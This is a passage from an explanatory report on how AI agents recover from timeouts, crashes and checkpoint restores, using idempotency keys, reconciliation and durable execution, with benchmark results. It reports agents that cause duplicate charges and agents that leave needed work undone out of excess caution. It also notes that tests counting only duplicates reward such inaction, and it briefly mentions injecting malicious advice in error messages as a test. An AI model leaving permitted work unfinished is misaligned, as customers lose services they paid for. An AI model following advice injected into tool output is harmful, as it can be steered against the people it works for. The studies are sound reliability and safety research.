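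The benchmark has four software-engineering tasks: starting an automated workflow, opening an issue, publishing a release and posting a review comment. In the main test, the original call has timed out and a lookup finds nothing. The agent learns from the prompt that the lookup may be outdated and that the original request may still take effect. It also gets the request's idempotency key and an assurance that the service will recognise a repeat with that key. The agent then makes one decision.

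The benchmark works out what that decision would cause in each of three hidden worlds that fit what the agent has seen. The number of effects in each world is:

| Decision | Original took effect, but the lookup is outdated | Original takes effect later | Original failed for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retry with no key or a different one | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Leave the matter unresolved | 1 | 1 | 0 |

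Retrying with the original idempotency key is the only option that produces exactly one effect whether or not the original request took effect. A retry without that key produces one effect only if the original request happened to fail, and otherwise creates a duplicate. Taking no further action never causes a duplicate, but it leaves the work undone if the original request failed.

### A second key with a tempting name

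Liu and colleagues then added a second key to the prompt, one that the original request had not used. Retrying with this key would give no protection. The prompt still identified the correct key and explained that different keys don't protect against each other, so the right decision did not change. GPT-5.6 Luna's decisions nevertheless depended heavily on how the prompt described the second key:

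| Description of the second key | Reused the correct key | Used the second key | Left unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second key | 40 of 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 of 40 | 0 | 1 |
| An unrelated key | 22 of 40 | 0 | 18 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 of 40 | 11 | 19 |

The word "recovery" may have suggested that the second key was meant for this situation. With three similar phrases, such as "Possible recovery key", Luna reused the correct key in 27 of 120 decisions, nearly the same result as before. With three neutral phrases, such as "Another key string", it reused the correct key in 113 of 120.

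GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra chose correctly every time when tested on the original descriptions, so not all models have this weakness. The test used only four tasks, and the researchers chose the phrases. Still, agents rely partly on a tool's description after a fault, and a developer could easily write a misleading label without noticing.

The order of the options mattered too. In another experiment, the prompt offered no key and gave little information about the lookup, so no retry was justified. With the lookup labelled as weak evidence, GPT-5.6 Terra retried in 79% of decisions when "retry" came first in the list of options and 97% when it came later. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 56% and 78%. Most of the effect came from two of the four tasks. A retry rate from a multiple-choice test may therefore partly reflect the order of the options.

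Results from single decisions can also differ from results on full tasks. In one of RetryBench's supporting tests, GPT-5.6 Sol left the matter unresolved in all 128 decisions. In LIMBO, the same model caused duplicates in 65% of late-commit runs. These results don't contradict each other, because the tasks and settings differ. An agent in LIMBO also keeps working after its first decision, so it has more chances to repeat the write.

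### Why duplicates are not enough to count

A ranking based only on duplicates would put an agent that never retries at the top, even if it left customers without the renewals they had ordered.

Luna's results show how much such a ranking can miss. Luna caused no duplicates whether the prompt called the second key an "Alternative key string" or unrelated. But it left 18 of 40 decisions unresolved when the prompt called the key unrelated, compared with one under the other description. These unresolved decisions left the action undone in 18 of 120 outcomes across the three hidden worlds, compared with one.

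Counting correct final states is only partly informative, because an agent that left every decision unresolved would still end with exactly one effect in the two of three worlds where the original request produced that effect. Liu and colleagues therefore also report how often the agent both reached the correct state and resolved the task. Luna did so in 117 of 120 outcomes with the "Alternative key string" and 66 of 120 with the unrelated key.

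*Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (Retinraj, 2026) found a much larger gap when it tested GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on simulated invoices, tickets and payments. Each run began just after a write had returned an uncertain result, and the task asked for exactly one such action. In 576 runs the write had never taken effect, so the agent needed to send it again, but the agents did so in only 39. They caused no duplicates in any of the 1,728 runs with this task wording, so they would have scored perfectly on a test that counted only duplicates.

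If Retinraj had pooled all the runs, the agents' success rate would also have looked respectable, at 69%. The agents completed only 7% of the work that depended on them, through 39 successful retries. In the other 1,152 runs, the work was done by the end because the original write had taken effect or was about to.

"Exactly one" in the instruction could mean one effect or one attempt. Retinraj added a sentence explaining that it meant the final effect, along with a procedure for checking and retrying. The agents then completed all 576 missing writes, again without a duplicate.

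Half of the error messages in these runs also contained malicious advice, but a follow-up with neutral messages gave much the same result. With neither the sentence about the final effect nor the procedure, agents completed 9 of 144 missing writes. With only the sentence, they completed 142, and with only the procedure, all 144. The procedure told agents almost exactly what to do, so the result for the sentence is better evidence that the models had misread the task.

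Li's instruction to act exactly once had no comparable effect on completion. LIMBO's tasks state the required outcome, such as exactly one post containing the version number on each platform, which may have made it clearer that a failed attempt doesn't count.

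## Why is checking before a retry not always enough?

Frontier models in the LIMBO tests usually checked for an earlier effect before retrying, yet they caused duplicates in 56% of runs where the original request was still in progress. A timeline shows how this happens. Suppose an agent is charging a customer $1,200 through a billing tool that accepts no idempotency key:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
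| 0 s | The agent sends the charge |
| 30 s | The harness stops waiting and reports a timeout |
| 31 s | The agent looks up the customer's charges and finds none |
| 32 s | The agent sends the charge again and gets a receipt |
| 90 s | The service finishes the original request and charges the card again |

The lookup at 31 seconds was correct, but the agent needed to know whether the original request could still go through, and a list of past charges can't show that.

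### Why better checking can't solve this

Li proves that no checking strategy can avoid the problem entirely. When a write that does harm if repeated and accepts no idempotency key times out, the network may have lost the request, or the request may take effect δ seconds after the timeout. Lookups may lag by λ seconds, and the agent can act only on what it observes.

Li's Proposition 1 concerns an agent that always completes the task within *T* seconds of the timeout when the request is lost. It says that this agent always causes a duplicate when the request is merely slow, provided δ is greater than *T* + λ. The proof has three steps:

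1. When the request is lost, the agent can complete the task only by sending it again, so it does this within *T* seconds.
2. When the request is slow, every lookup up to that moment returns the same result as if the request were lost. The agent has the same information, so it sends the request again.
3. The retry takes effect, and so does the original.

If an agent always finishes within 10 minutes of a timeout and lookups lag by 2 minutes, it will duplicate every request that takes effect more than 12 minutes after the timeout. By the same reasoning, an agent that resends 70% of lost requests within 10 minutes also resends 70% of the very slow ones.

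The proposition doesn't show how common such slow requests are. It also depends on several assumptions, and each suggests a way out:

| Assumption | Way out |
|---|---|
| Repeating the write does harm | Use an idempotent operation, such as setting an end date |
| The service accepts no key | Retry with the original key |
| Nobody knows how long a request can stay in progress | Publish a limit, so that the agent can wait |
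| Lookups show only finished effects | Offer a status query that also shows requests in progress |
| The agent always completes the task when the request is lost | Let the agent stop or ask a person, which may leave the work undone |

### How long should an agent wait?

If a service guarantees that a request takes effect within a certain time or never, the agent can wait for that time plus the lookup lag and then check. An empty result then shows that the request will never take effect. Few services publish such a limit, and none of the tools in LIMBO has one.

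Li tested waiting by building an assumed time limit into the harness. When the agent tried to repeat a timed-out write, the harness held the repeat until the limit and any documented lag had passed since the original request. It then looked for the effect and sent the repeat only if the effect was missing. The original request took effect either after exactly 90 seconds or after a random delay of 40 seconds to 2 hours, with a delay of 1 to 2 minutes as likely as one of 1 to 2 hours.

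The table shows exactly-once success for four models, with the average simulated length of a run in brackets:

| Recovery method | Fixed 90-second delay | Delay of 40 seconds to 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Agent decides alone | 39% (2.9 min) | 34% (2.8 min) |
| Harness waits 60 seconds | 43% (3.2 min) | 42% (2.9 min) |
| Harness waits 120 seconds | 99% (3.8 min) | Not tested |
| Harness waits 5 minutes | 99% (6.2 min) | 67% (6.1 min) |
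| Harness waits 15 minutes | Not tested | 71% (14.3 min) |
| Harness waits 1 hour | Not tested | 84% (49.9 min) |
| Every write accepts a key | 91% (0.9 min) | 92% (0.9 min) |
| Every write accepts a key, and software attaches it | 93% (1.5 min) | 94% (1.5 min) |

Waiting works very well when the limit is short and known. With a fixed delay, it did better than keys because agents sometimes left the key off their first attempt. With random delays, an hour was long enough for only 82% of requests. For the rest, every retry caused a duplicate, so the run succeeded only if the agent never retried.

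Li also tested an ideal harness that was given the time each request would take effect and waited until then. It reached 99% under the random delays, but the average run took 19.5 minutes. The percentages depend on the delays Li chose, but any fixed wait will fail when a request takes longer than the wait.

### Accurate answers and final answers

A status query can correctly report what has happened so far without establishing that nothing more will happen. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats accuracy and finality as separate properties of a tool. At 31 seconds in the timeline, "no charges found" is accurate but not final. Retrying without a key would be safe only after a final answer, such as "The request has failed and will not run."

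The result of an accurate query can be final if the service guarantees a maximum processing time for the request in question and that time has passed. A retry may have its own limit, so the agent can't assume the retry has finished when the original request's time is up. A reply that only confirms receipt of a request isn't final.

Li measured how well accurate checks work on their own by giving the harness perfect knowledge of the current state, with no lag. When the original request took effect after 90 seconds, exactly-once success was only 54%. It rose to 100% when the harness could also see requests in progress.

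### When a lookup is worse than none

As noted earlier, a lagging lookup can miss a charge even when the original request has already finished.

To isolate this problem, Li looked only at cases where the acknowledgement was lost and the agent checked before deciding whether to retry. The duplicate rate was 13.4% with lagging lookups and 0.8% with up-to-date ones. The write had already taken effect in every case, so late commits did not contribute to the difference.

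Agents usually rely on a lookup when they have one. When a write had taken effect despite the fault, frontier models checked in 96% of runs with up-to-date lookups and 89% of runs with lagging ones. On X, the only platform without a lookup, they usually asked the operator instead and caused fewer duplicates.

Statements about lag and consistency in the tool descriptions help somewhat. When Li removed them all, the duplicate rate in matched runs rose from 22% to 34%.

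### Why repeating with the same key works

If both requests in the timeline had carried the same idempotency key, the retry at 32 seconds would have charged the card, and the service would have skipped the original at 90 seconds.

Under Li's Proposition 2, an agent that keeps repeating a request with the same key until it gets an acknowledgement causes exactly one effect, whether the original request was lost, completed, late, interrupted or delivered twice. For this to hold, the service must carry out the request for each key at most once and return the original outcome for repeats. If a batch of changes stops partway, a repeat with the same key must continue from that point.

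The proof combines two guarantees. The request takes effect at most once because the original and every copy, including any made by the network, carry the same key. It takes effect at least once because the agent keeps sending until the service confirms it.

The second half of the proof assumes that the service will eventually confirm success, which real services don't always do. Stripe's API v1 can save a server error under a key and return it for every repeat, so an agent could keep repeating the request without getting confirmation. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* advises treating the outcome as unknown, looking up the charge and checking Stripe's event notifications. The agent should not switch to a new key until it knows what happened to the original request.

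### When keys fail

**The service checks the key but doesn't reserve it.** Retinraj simulated a service that checks each incoming request's key against completed writes but doesn't record which keys are in progress. The original request passes the check but is slow to finish. A retry with the same key also passes and charges the card. The original then charges the card again without another check.

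Retinraj tested every sequence of up to four agent actions in this simulation. Always reusing the original key prevented duplicates if the service reserved keys, but not if it only checked them on arrival. In the second case, retrying only after the service reported that the write was absent prevented duplicates, but they returned when Retinraj made the service report "absent" while the original write was still in progress.

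In six runs, GPT-6 Luna tried to repeat a write just after the service had reported it as in progress. The safeguards or the reserved key prevented any harm. When Retinraj replayed the same actions against the weaker service with no other safeguard, all six produced duplicates.

*When AI Agents Commit* (2026) describes a sound way to reserve a key. The service records the key in the same all-or-nothing database transaction as the effect, and the database allows only one record per key. A second request with the same key waits for the first to finish. If the first succeeds, the second gets the first one's receipt. If the first fails, its record disappears and the second can run. This can't cover a card payment, because the payment happens outside the database.

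A service can also reject a repeated request while the original is still running. Stripe does this with a conflict error (HTTP status 409), and the caller should wait, then retry with the same idempotency key. An agent that treats the conflict as a failure and retries with a new key could start a second charge.

**The service ignores the key.** *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026) proposes a standard way to send keys, but it was still a draft as of October 2026. It warns that a client can't assume a service will use a key unless the service is already known to support keys. In LIMBO, for example, the tool for publishing social posts accepts a key for every platform, but only Mastodon uses it.

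**The key expires.** The draft lets each service decide how long its keys last, so the caller has to compare that lifetime with the longest gap between attempts. *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (Sharma, 2026) calculates this gap for payment software that repeats recent work after a crash. In one example, the software saves its progress every minute, takes 30 seconds to restart and may stay down for 45 minutes. Working through the backlog could take as long as the outage, so an order might wait about an hour and a half for its second attempt. Chargebee's 30-minute keys would have expired by then, while Stripe's 24-hour keys would still work.

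Sharma killed a real process connected to a simulated payment provider, with idempotency key lifetimes shortened to 30 seconds. In all six scenarios where the retry arrived after the key had expired, the customer paid twice. When keys never expired, the customer paid once. Even then, the customer paid twice if the software sent no key or created a new one for each attempt.

An early version of this experiment used key lifetimes of 1.2 seconds. Restarting the process took about six seconds, so every key expired in every scenario, and the results wrongly seemed to confirm every predicted fault. Sharma lengthened the lifetimes and added runs in which the key should last long enough, to check that they produced only one charge.

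Tests that simulate only short outages can also miss expired keys. Among the configurations Sharma generated, simulating outages of up to five minutes would reveal only 15% of the timing faults. Finding all of them required outages of up to 12 hours.

If callers still don't know the outcome 24 hours after the original request, Stripe advises them to stop retrying, with either the old key or a new one, and to contact Stripe if they can't establish what happened. In Stripe's API v2, the limit is 30 days.

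**The caller changes the key.** Agents in LIMBO occasionally changed the key when retrying, as described earlier. *The End of Consensus Research?* (2026) found the same mistake in Bodega, a system that keeps copies of data on several machines. Bodega's client gives each retry a new identifier. In one possible sequence, a client sets a value to 1, but the reply is late. Another client reads the 1 and changes it to 2. The original client then retries and sets the value back to 1.

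Setting a value to 1 is idempotent if nothing else changes the value between repeats, but here a late repeat erased someone else's change. An agent could do the same to a subscription by repeating "set the end date to 2027" after a colleague had extended it to 2028.

How the key is created also matters. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) computes it from the agent's identity, the action type, the request contents and a time period. If the software recomputed the key for a retry, the key would change if the retry fell in the next time period or the description was reworded. Leaving out the time period could block a second, genuine purchase of the same item. Creating a random key once and saving it with the task avoids both problems.

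Even a working key doesn't show the agent whether its first attempt succeeded. When Xu kept keys and switched off the step that checks outcomes after a crash, no duplicates occurred, but the outcomes of all 100 interrupted actions remained ambiguous. Someone still had to repeat the actions or investigate them.

### A rule for deciding when to retry

Liu and colleagues also write RetryBench's test for a justified retry as a formal rule. Let *a* be the proposed retry, including its key if it has one. Let *o* be what the agent has observed and *c* the tool's contract. *W*(*o*, *c*) is the set of worlds consistent with both. The retry is admissible if

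Protected(*a*, *c*) or, for every *w* in *W*(*o*, *c*), Terminal(*w*) and EffectFree(*w*)

Protected means the service guarantees that repeating the request with this key will have no further effect. The guarantee must cover the same operation and contents, and the key must still be valid. Terminal means the original request has ended, and EffectFree means it changed nothing.

At 32 seconds in the timeline, a retry without a key is inadmissible because the original request may still be running. A retry with the original key is admissible if the service supports it. A retry without a key becomes admissible once a guaranteed time limit has passed and an up-to-date lookup still finds nothing. If the observations contradict the contract, no possible world is consistent with both, and the agent must treat this as an error rather than as permission to retry.

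The rule forbids a retry even if the chance of a late commit is one in a million. That seems sensible for a large payment but too strict for an internal notification. A company that accepts some risk would need to weigh the harm from a duplicate against the harm from leaving the work undone.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues built a similar check into software that tracks every state that fits the evidence and blocks any action that could cause a new violation in one of them. The agent can still make a query, wait, retry safely, compensate for an earlier action or hand the task to a person.

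In 37 simulated cases, four methods of choosing among the allowed actions, ranging from fixed rules to a search several steps ahead, each completed 28 tasks with evidence that they had done so safely. The search took 9.5 seconds of computing in total, compared with 0.14 seconds for the fixed rules, but completed no more tasks.

In two other cases, the goal was met, but the software could not certify a safe completion. In one, the service had no query that could confirm the write had taken effect. In the other, the write took effect after the agent's authorisation had expired.

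Two small language models, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash, safely completed only 9 of 58 runs when they had to choose actions from the evidence alone, and the software blocked 317 of their 399 proposals as unsafe. They completed 30 of 58 when the software also recommended a next action. Having the evidence was evidently not enough for these models to work out which actions were safe.

These results depend on the software having received a list of every possible outcome and delay, including those of future retries. A real service would rarely provide such a list, and an outcome missing from it could make an unsafe action look safe.

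### What happens when every write accepts a key

Li tested the effect of keys by adding them to every non-idempotent write in LIMBO and describing them in the tool instructions. Nothing else changed. Agents used the keys in 98% of runs with a fault, and the overall duplicate rate for the four models fell from 28% to 4%. By type of fault, the rates were:

| Fault | Standard tools | Keys on every write |
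|---|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | 9% | 4% |
| Misleading server error | 21% | 6% |
| Interrupted batch | 25% | 0% |
| Late commit | 61% | 9% |
| Redelivery | 74% | 7% |

This is strong evidence that missing keys caused most of the duplicates, since the agents and faults were otherwise the same. The setup was also close to a best case for keys, because the simulated services recognised them even on late and redelivered requests, unlike Retinraj's service that checked only on arrival.

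The result fits the earlier finding that the model mattered most when a lookup could reveal the outcome, while the tool's contract mattered most for late commits and redeliveries. In a separate experiment with only frontier models, the contract explained 88% of the variation for late commits and redeliveries, and the model explained 2%. If every tool accepted keys, the contract would explain much less, because the tools would no longer differ in that respect.

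## What happens when the agent itself crashes and is restarted?

Idempotency keys prevented most duplicates in Li's tests, but the agents kept running and could look up the keys they had already used. When a harness crashes, the agent loses everything the harness has not saved. If that includes the receipt for the $1,200 charge, the restarted agent has no timeout to investigate and no reason to suspect that the customer has already paid.

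### What a checkpoint saves

A checkpoint is a saved copy of an agent's state that it can resume from. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 12 systems that make checkpoints and studied five closely. Of these five, LangGraph and CrewAI are frameworks for building agents, Hermes and Cline are ready-made agents, and E2B provides isolated computers, called sandboxes, for agents to work in.

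| System | What it saves | When it saves |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Conversation, intermediate results and pending steps | After each round of steps |
| CrewAI | Task progress, outputs and the agents' memory | After each task, by default |
| Hermes | Project files | Before changing a file or running a destructive command |
| Cline | Project files, linked to a point in the task history | After file changes and terminal commands |
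| E2B | All files and memory in the sandbox, including running programs | When the developer's code requests it |

None of these checkpoints includes outside services, so restoring one can undo a change to a project file but not the $1,200 charge to the customer's card.

A restore may cover only part of the agent's state. Cline lets a user restore the project files while keeping the current task history. The agent could then rely on a test that passed on code the restore has replaced.

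Resuming also repeats some work. LangChain's *Durable execution*, in the LangGraph documentation, explains that a resumed run starts again from the beginning of the current node, which is one step in the agent's workflow, rather than from the line of code where it stopped. If a single node charges the card and then extends the subscription, a crash between the two makes the resumed run charge the card again.

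LangChain advises developers to wrap each of these operations in its own task. LangGraph then saves the result of the charge separately and reuses it when the agent resumes. A task that started but did not finish runs again, so developers also need idempotency keys or a check for existing results.

With the "sync" setting, LangGraph saves each checkpoint before the next step begins. With "async", it saves while the next step runs, so a crash can lose the latest checkpoint. With "exit", it saves only when the run ends or pauses, so a crash loses all progress since the run began or last paused.

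### Acting first or recording first

Saving more often shortens the gap between an action and its record but can't eliminate it. For example, the agent runtime *L3M* (2026) rebuilds the whole conversation from a log after a crash, but charging a card and logging the charge are still two operations, and a crash can happen between them.

Wu and colleagues tested 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, both with the action before the checkpoint that recorded it and with the checkpoint first. They interrupted each workflow between the two steps, then resumed it. Recovery went wrong in 90 workflows when the action came first, typically because the agent repeated it. With the checkpoint first, recovery went wrong in 93 because the resumed agent skipped an action that had never happened.

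These rates are high because the researchers put every failure in the gap, so they don't show how often a real crash would happen there. In 1,735 runs of ordinary benchmark tasks, restoring a random checkpoint left the agent without a record of a lasting outside effect in only 2.3% of runs. Most of those tasks involved local files, databases or simulated environments, so the share could be much higher for an agent that mostly sends invoices.

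### Durable execution

Durable execution uses a more detailed log. As *Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows* (2026) describes it, the engine records every external call while the program runs. After a crash, it runs the program again from the beginning but takes the results of completed calls from the log. TanStack's *replay and resume*, the documentation for one such engine, gives the procedure for each step:

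1. Search the log for a result with this step's identifier.
2. If there is one, return it without running the step.
3. If there isn't, run the step and record its result.

If the log contains the receipt for the $1,200 charge, the restarted program receives it and goes on to extend the subscription. If the crash came after the charge but before the engine logged it, the third instruction applies and the program charges the card again.

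AWS's *Idempotency and retries*, a guide to Amazon's durable execution software, describes two ways to handle a step interrupted by a crash. By default, each step runs at least once, so an interrupted step runs again. Developers can instead have a step run at most once per attempt. The software then waits for confirmation that it has recorded the start of the step before running it. If a crash interrupts the step, the restarted program gets an error instead of running the step again.

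That setting limits each attempt, not the whole workflow. An automatic retry would start a new attempt and could charge the card again, so developers must also turn retries off. Without an idempotency key, the customer would pay the following amounts:

| When the crash comes | At least once (default) | At most once, with no retries |
|---|---|---|
| After recording the start, before the charge | $1,200 | $0 |
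| After the charge, before recording its result | $2,400 | $1,200 |
| After recording the result | $1,200 | $1,200 |

AWS says the second setting guarantees that the step runs exactly once, but "at most once" would be more accurate, because the customer in the first row never pays. The restarted program gets the same error in the first two rows, so it can't tell whether the customer has paid $1,200 or nothing.

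This method suits agents less well than ordinary programs. Replay works only if the program makes the same calls in the same order as before. *LogAct* (2026) points out that an agent has no such fixed order, because the model chooses each step as it goes, and that many agent actions have no predefined undo.

Recording the model's replies solves part of this problem. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that replays recorded model replies and tool results up to a chosen checkpoint, without contacting the model or the tools. After the checkpoint, the system calls both live, and the model has to write its next request from scratch.

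### A restarted model writes a new request

Duplicate detection still works after a restart if the program's saved state contains the original identifier. But if a language model generates the identifier after the checkpoint, it will generate a different one after a restore.

Zheng and colleagues demonstrated this in their ACRFence paper with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on the Qwen3-32B model. The agent had to transfer money through a simulated bank that recognised repeated transfers by their identifiers. In all 10 trials where the agent was restored to a checkpoint from just before the transfer, it sent the transfer again under a new identifier and the bank paid twice. The 10 trials without a restore produced no duplicates.

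Ten trials with one model are too few to estimate a general rate, but the mechanism doesn't depend on how capable the model is, because no model can reproduce a random identifier that is no longer in its history. The rest of the request can also change, since small rounding differences in the hardware can alter a model's output even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. When Wu and colleagues replayed agents three times from the same restored state, they found differences that could affect the task's outcome in 67.7% of runs.

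AWS tells developers to generate the idempotency key in its own step, so that the key is saved in the log before the charge begins. A key generated outside a step changes on every replay, so it can't prevent a duplicate charge.

Zheng and colleagues propose a safeguard, also called ACRFence, that logs every irreversible call. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new call with the log. If the new call meant the same thing as an old one, the agent would get the old reply. If it differed in substance, for example by having a different recipient, ACRFence would block it until someone explicitly approved a new branch of the task. The researchers had not built it, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a call. They also warn that people could deliberately abuse restores, so access to restores is a security matter.

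A survey of 12 agent frameworks and tools found at least 45 reported problems with repeated or leftover effects. Users reported that LangGraph reran tools when it resumed, CrewAI resent emails and the automation tool n8n repeated charges. None of the 12 ensured that each tool call took effect exactly once. The reports don't show how often these failures happen, and some had nothing to do with restarts. In the code editor Cursor, for instance, undoing one agent's work also reverted the work of others.

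### What a correct restart would guarantee

Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, defines six properties that a framework should have when it resumes a run. Applied to the renewal, they are:

| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Prefix continuation | The agent continues from its last saved state |
| Effect exactly-once | The agent does not repeat a charge it has already made |
| Recovery determinism | Two restarts from identical records skip and repeat the same steps |
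| Checkpoint validity | The framework refuses to save malformed data |
| Consume-once | One approval from a manager allows one charge |
| Fork determinism | If the manager deliberately goes back and answers "no" instead of "yes", the new branch follows the "no" |

A framework that never resumed anything would satisfy all six, so Khan adds a requirement that the run eventually finishes.

Consume-once and fork determinism can conflict. If the manager's "yes" arrives twice, the second could be an accidental repeat, which the framework should ignore, or a deliberate request for a new branch, which it should carry out. Khan proves that no framework can always handle both cases correctly unless the message carries a mark that distinguishes them. The proof resembles Li's argument about timeouts, in that the framework receives the same input in both cases but should act differently.

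Khan tested the versions of five frameworks that were current in July 2026, four months after the ACRFence survey. Most of the tests used small fixed programs instead of language models, and they counted effects outside the framework's saved state.

| Framework | What happened on resuming |
|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.9 | Repeated completed work after a crash, but not after a pause for approval |
| CrewAI 1.15.2 | Repeated completed work, although its documentation promises not to |
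| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2 | Repeated code that came before a wait for a person, as its documentation warns |
| pydantic-graph 1.107.1 | Could not resume after a crash in the middle of a step |
| AutoGen AgentChat 0.7.5 | Repeated nothing when it restored a saved state |

LangGraph could have avoided rerunning the completed task, because it had already saved the task's result when Khan killed the process. Khan also killed a two-task program after each of the five operations that saved its progress. The program repeated completed work in every case except the last, when it had already finished.

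CrewAI's duplicate was harder to see. After the restore, CrewAI rebuilt its state from the original starting values and reran a completed step. This left its final counter correct, so a tester who checked only the framework's state would have passed the run. Only the outside record showed that the effect had occurred twice.

LangGraph also failed to limit an approval to a single use when several processes answered the same approval request at nearly the same time. The approved action ran twice in each of 10 trials with two processes, and 16 times in every trial with 16 processes. LangGraph accepted each answer that arrived while the approved step was still running, so a slow payment call would leave more time for the error. This could happen in practice if two servers picked up the same paused run.

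### What has changed since the survey

LangGraph has made the most visible changes. LangChain's changelog lists a fix in version 1.1 that stops replays from reusing old answers to approval requests. Khan still found a related error in version 1.2.9, where giving a second, different answer to an old request produced the result of the first answer. Version 1.2 added time limits for steps, error handlers that can start a compensating action, and a graceful shutdown that finishes the current round of steps and saves a checkpoint. The shutdown helps with planned restarts but not sudden crashes.

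Releasebot's *LangGraph Updates & Release Notes* (2026) shows that version 1.2.20, released on 5 November, added a strict mode that rejects outdated answers to approval requests. The releases from then until 20 November list no fix for the problem of completed work being repeated after a crash. Developers can also use Temporal's *LangGraph integration*, which relies on a durable execution engine to save progress. That may prevent the failure to use saved results, but making a charge and recording it remain separate operations.

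### Xu's crash tests

Xu's study, published in November 2026, tested a runtime designed to recover from these crashes. For each action, the full version of the runtime does the following:

1. It checks that the agent has permission.
2. It records the action and marks it as in progress.
3. It sends the request with a stable idempotency key.
4. It saves sealed evidence of the result.
5. It marks the action as finished.

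After a crash, the runtime looks for saved evidence of the action's result. If there is none, it queries the target system to check whether the action took effect, a step called reconciliation. If the target system can't provide this information, the action stays unresolved.

Xu injected ten classes of fault:

| Stage | Faults |
|---|---|
| Before the action takes effect | Invalid permission; crash after recording the action; crash after marking it as in progress |
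| After the action takes effect | Reply lost or delayed; crash before the runtime marks it as finished |
| While saving records | Error when saving evidence; error when marking the action as finished |
| Other | Pause or sudden stop; repeated request; tampering with evidence |

Xu ran 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux, including 4,000 on each without faults. The actions were adding an alert, updating a ticket and changing a case's status. The target system recorded every change separately from the runtime, so Xu could compare the runtime's record with what had happened.

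Xu recorded 96 model responses to 24 cases before the trials and fed the same responses to every version of the runtime, so no language model ran during the trials. This makes the comparison between versions fair, but it tests only the runtime. In the ACRFence experiment, a restarted model rewrote its request with a new identifier. That could not happen in Xu's trials because the runtime assigned the identifiers.

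In 200 trials with a crash after the action or a repeated request, the full runtime never repeated an effect. Each of three simpler versions, which kept no lasting record of actions and did not suppress repeats, repeated an effect in 117. Xu left out 100 trials with lost or delayed replies because nothing confirmed that the fault had occurred. In a later experiment with confirmed faults, the full runtime repeated an effect in none of 100 trials, and the simpler versions did in 66 of 100.

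In that later experiment, the simpler versions repeated every alert and ticket update but none of the status changes. The target accepted a status change only if the case still had its old status, so it rejected the second attempt. Xu counted all the repeated ticket updates, though some may have been harmless because writing the same value twice can leave the ticket unchanged.

The 7,513 trials reused 24 cases, so the sample is less impressive than it looks. The paired results were identical on Windows and Linux. This shows that the runtime behaves consistently, but it is not an independent replication.

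### Preventing a repeat and knowing what happened

Xu removed the safeguards one at a time to find out which mattered. Without reconciliation, the runtime caused no duplicates but left the outcomes of all 100 interrupted actions unknown, whereas with reconciliation it determined all 100.

The renewal agent needs both an idempotency key, which makes a repeated request harmless, and reconciliation, which establishes whether the first request worked. If the agent restarts and finds the $1,200 charge marked as in progress, the key keeps a retry from charging the customer twice, but the agent still has to decide whether to extend the subscription. It may give away a year if it assumes the charge succeeded, or cut off a customer who has paid if it assumes the charge failed and stops.

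Repeating the request can sometimes answer both questions, because a service such as Stripe returns the original response when a request is repeated with the same idempotency key. Xu's runtime reported unfinished actions as ambiguous instead of resending them this way, and the figure of 100 out of 100 partly reflects that choice.

The runtime's own record of actions also mattered. Xu removed that record and the steps that depended on it but kept the target's protection against repeats. Again, none of the 300 trials produced duplicates. But in all 170 trials that tested for it, the target had made a change that the runtime never recorded as finished. Recovery succeeded in 200 of 300 trials, compared with all 300 for the full runtime.

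Reconciliation depends on the target correctly reporting whether an action took effect. None of Xu's ten faults was a late commit, so no action took effect after the target had reported that it hadn't.

### The price of recovery

The full runtime handled about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest version, 42 instead of 319 on Linux and 3 instead of 21 on Windows. Saving permissions and an ordinary log caused much of the slowdown, since a version with only those safeguards ran at roughly half the speed of the simplest one. Xu did not measure the slowdown from each of the other safeguards separately.

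This loss would matter in a system that processes thousands of actions a minute, but it may hardly matter for a single agent. On Windows, the median action took about 0.09 seconds longer, while a model often needs several seconds to write its next request. The increase at the 95th percentile was larger, at 1.3 seconds. Each action also used about 10 kilobytes of extra storage.

The requirement to save evidence had another drawback. When Xu caused evidence saves to fail, the full runtime left 75 of 100 actions unresolved. It sends each request before saving the evidence, so an action could take effect without the runtime ever marking it as finished.

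Whether to leave an action unresolved for lack of evidence depends on the action. A company may prefer to have someone investigate a $1,200 charge, but let the agent continue with incomplete records if the action was only an internal alert. Xu recommends that developers make this choice explicitly.

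## Which safeguards between the agent and its tools work, and what do they cost?

A company that uses an outside model and an outside billing service usually can't change either, but it can change the software that passes requests between them. That software can repeat failed calls, add advice to the prompt, check whether an earlier call took effect before retrying it, or undo a mistake afterwards. Xu's runtime combined several safeguards and ran at about one-seventh of the speed. Simpler safeguards add much less overhead, but they vary widely in usefulness, and one of the most common does serious harm.

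Li gave four models the same LIMBO tasks and faults under a range of safeguards. The table shows exactly-once success in runs with a fault:

| Safeguard | GPT-6 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | MAI-Code 1.1 Flash | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 77% | 74% | 59% | 15,500 |
| Automatic retries after timeouts, server errors and rate limits | 51% | 51% | 51% | 48% | 10,800 |
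| Automatic retries after clear refusals only | 80% | 77% | 74% | 59% | 14,700 |
| Advice in the prompt | 78% | 77% | 77% | 67% | 18,700 |
| Request to reflect after an error | 78% | 77% | 71% | 58% | 15,100 |
| Check before repeating a write | 78% | 77% | 73% | 62% | 15,700 |
| Guard | 76% | 77% | 76% | 76% | 15,800 |
| Perfect knowledge of the current state | 82% | 82% | 81% | 74% | 16,000 |
| Perfect knowledge, including requests in progress | 88% | 88% | 88% | 83% | 14,500 |

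No company could install the last two. They show how much a harness could achieve if it knew exactly what the services were doing.

### Automatic retries

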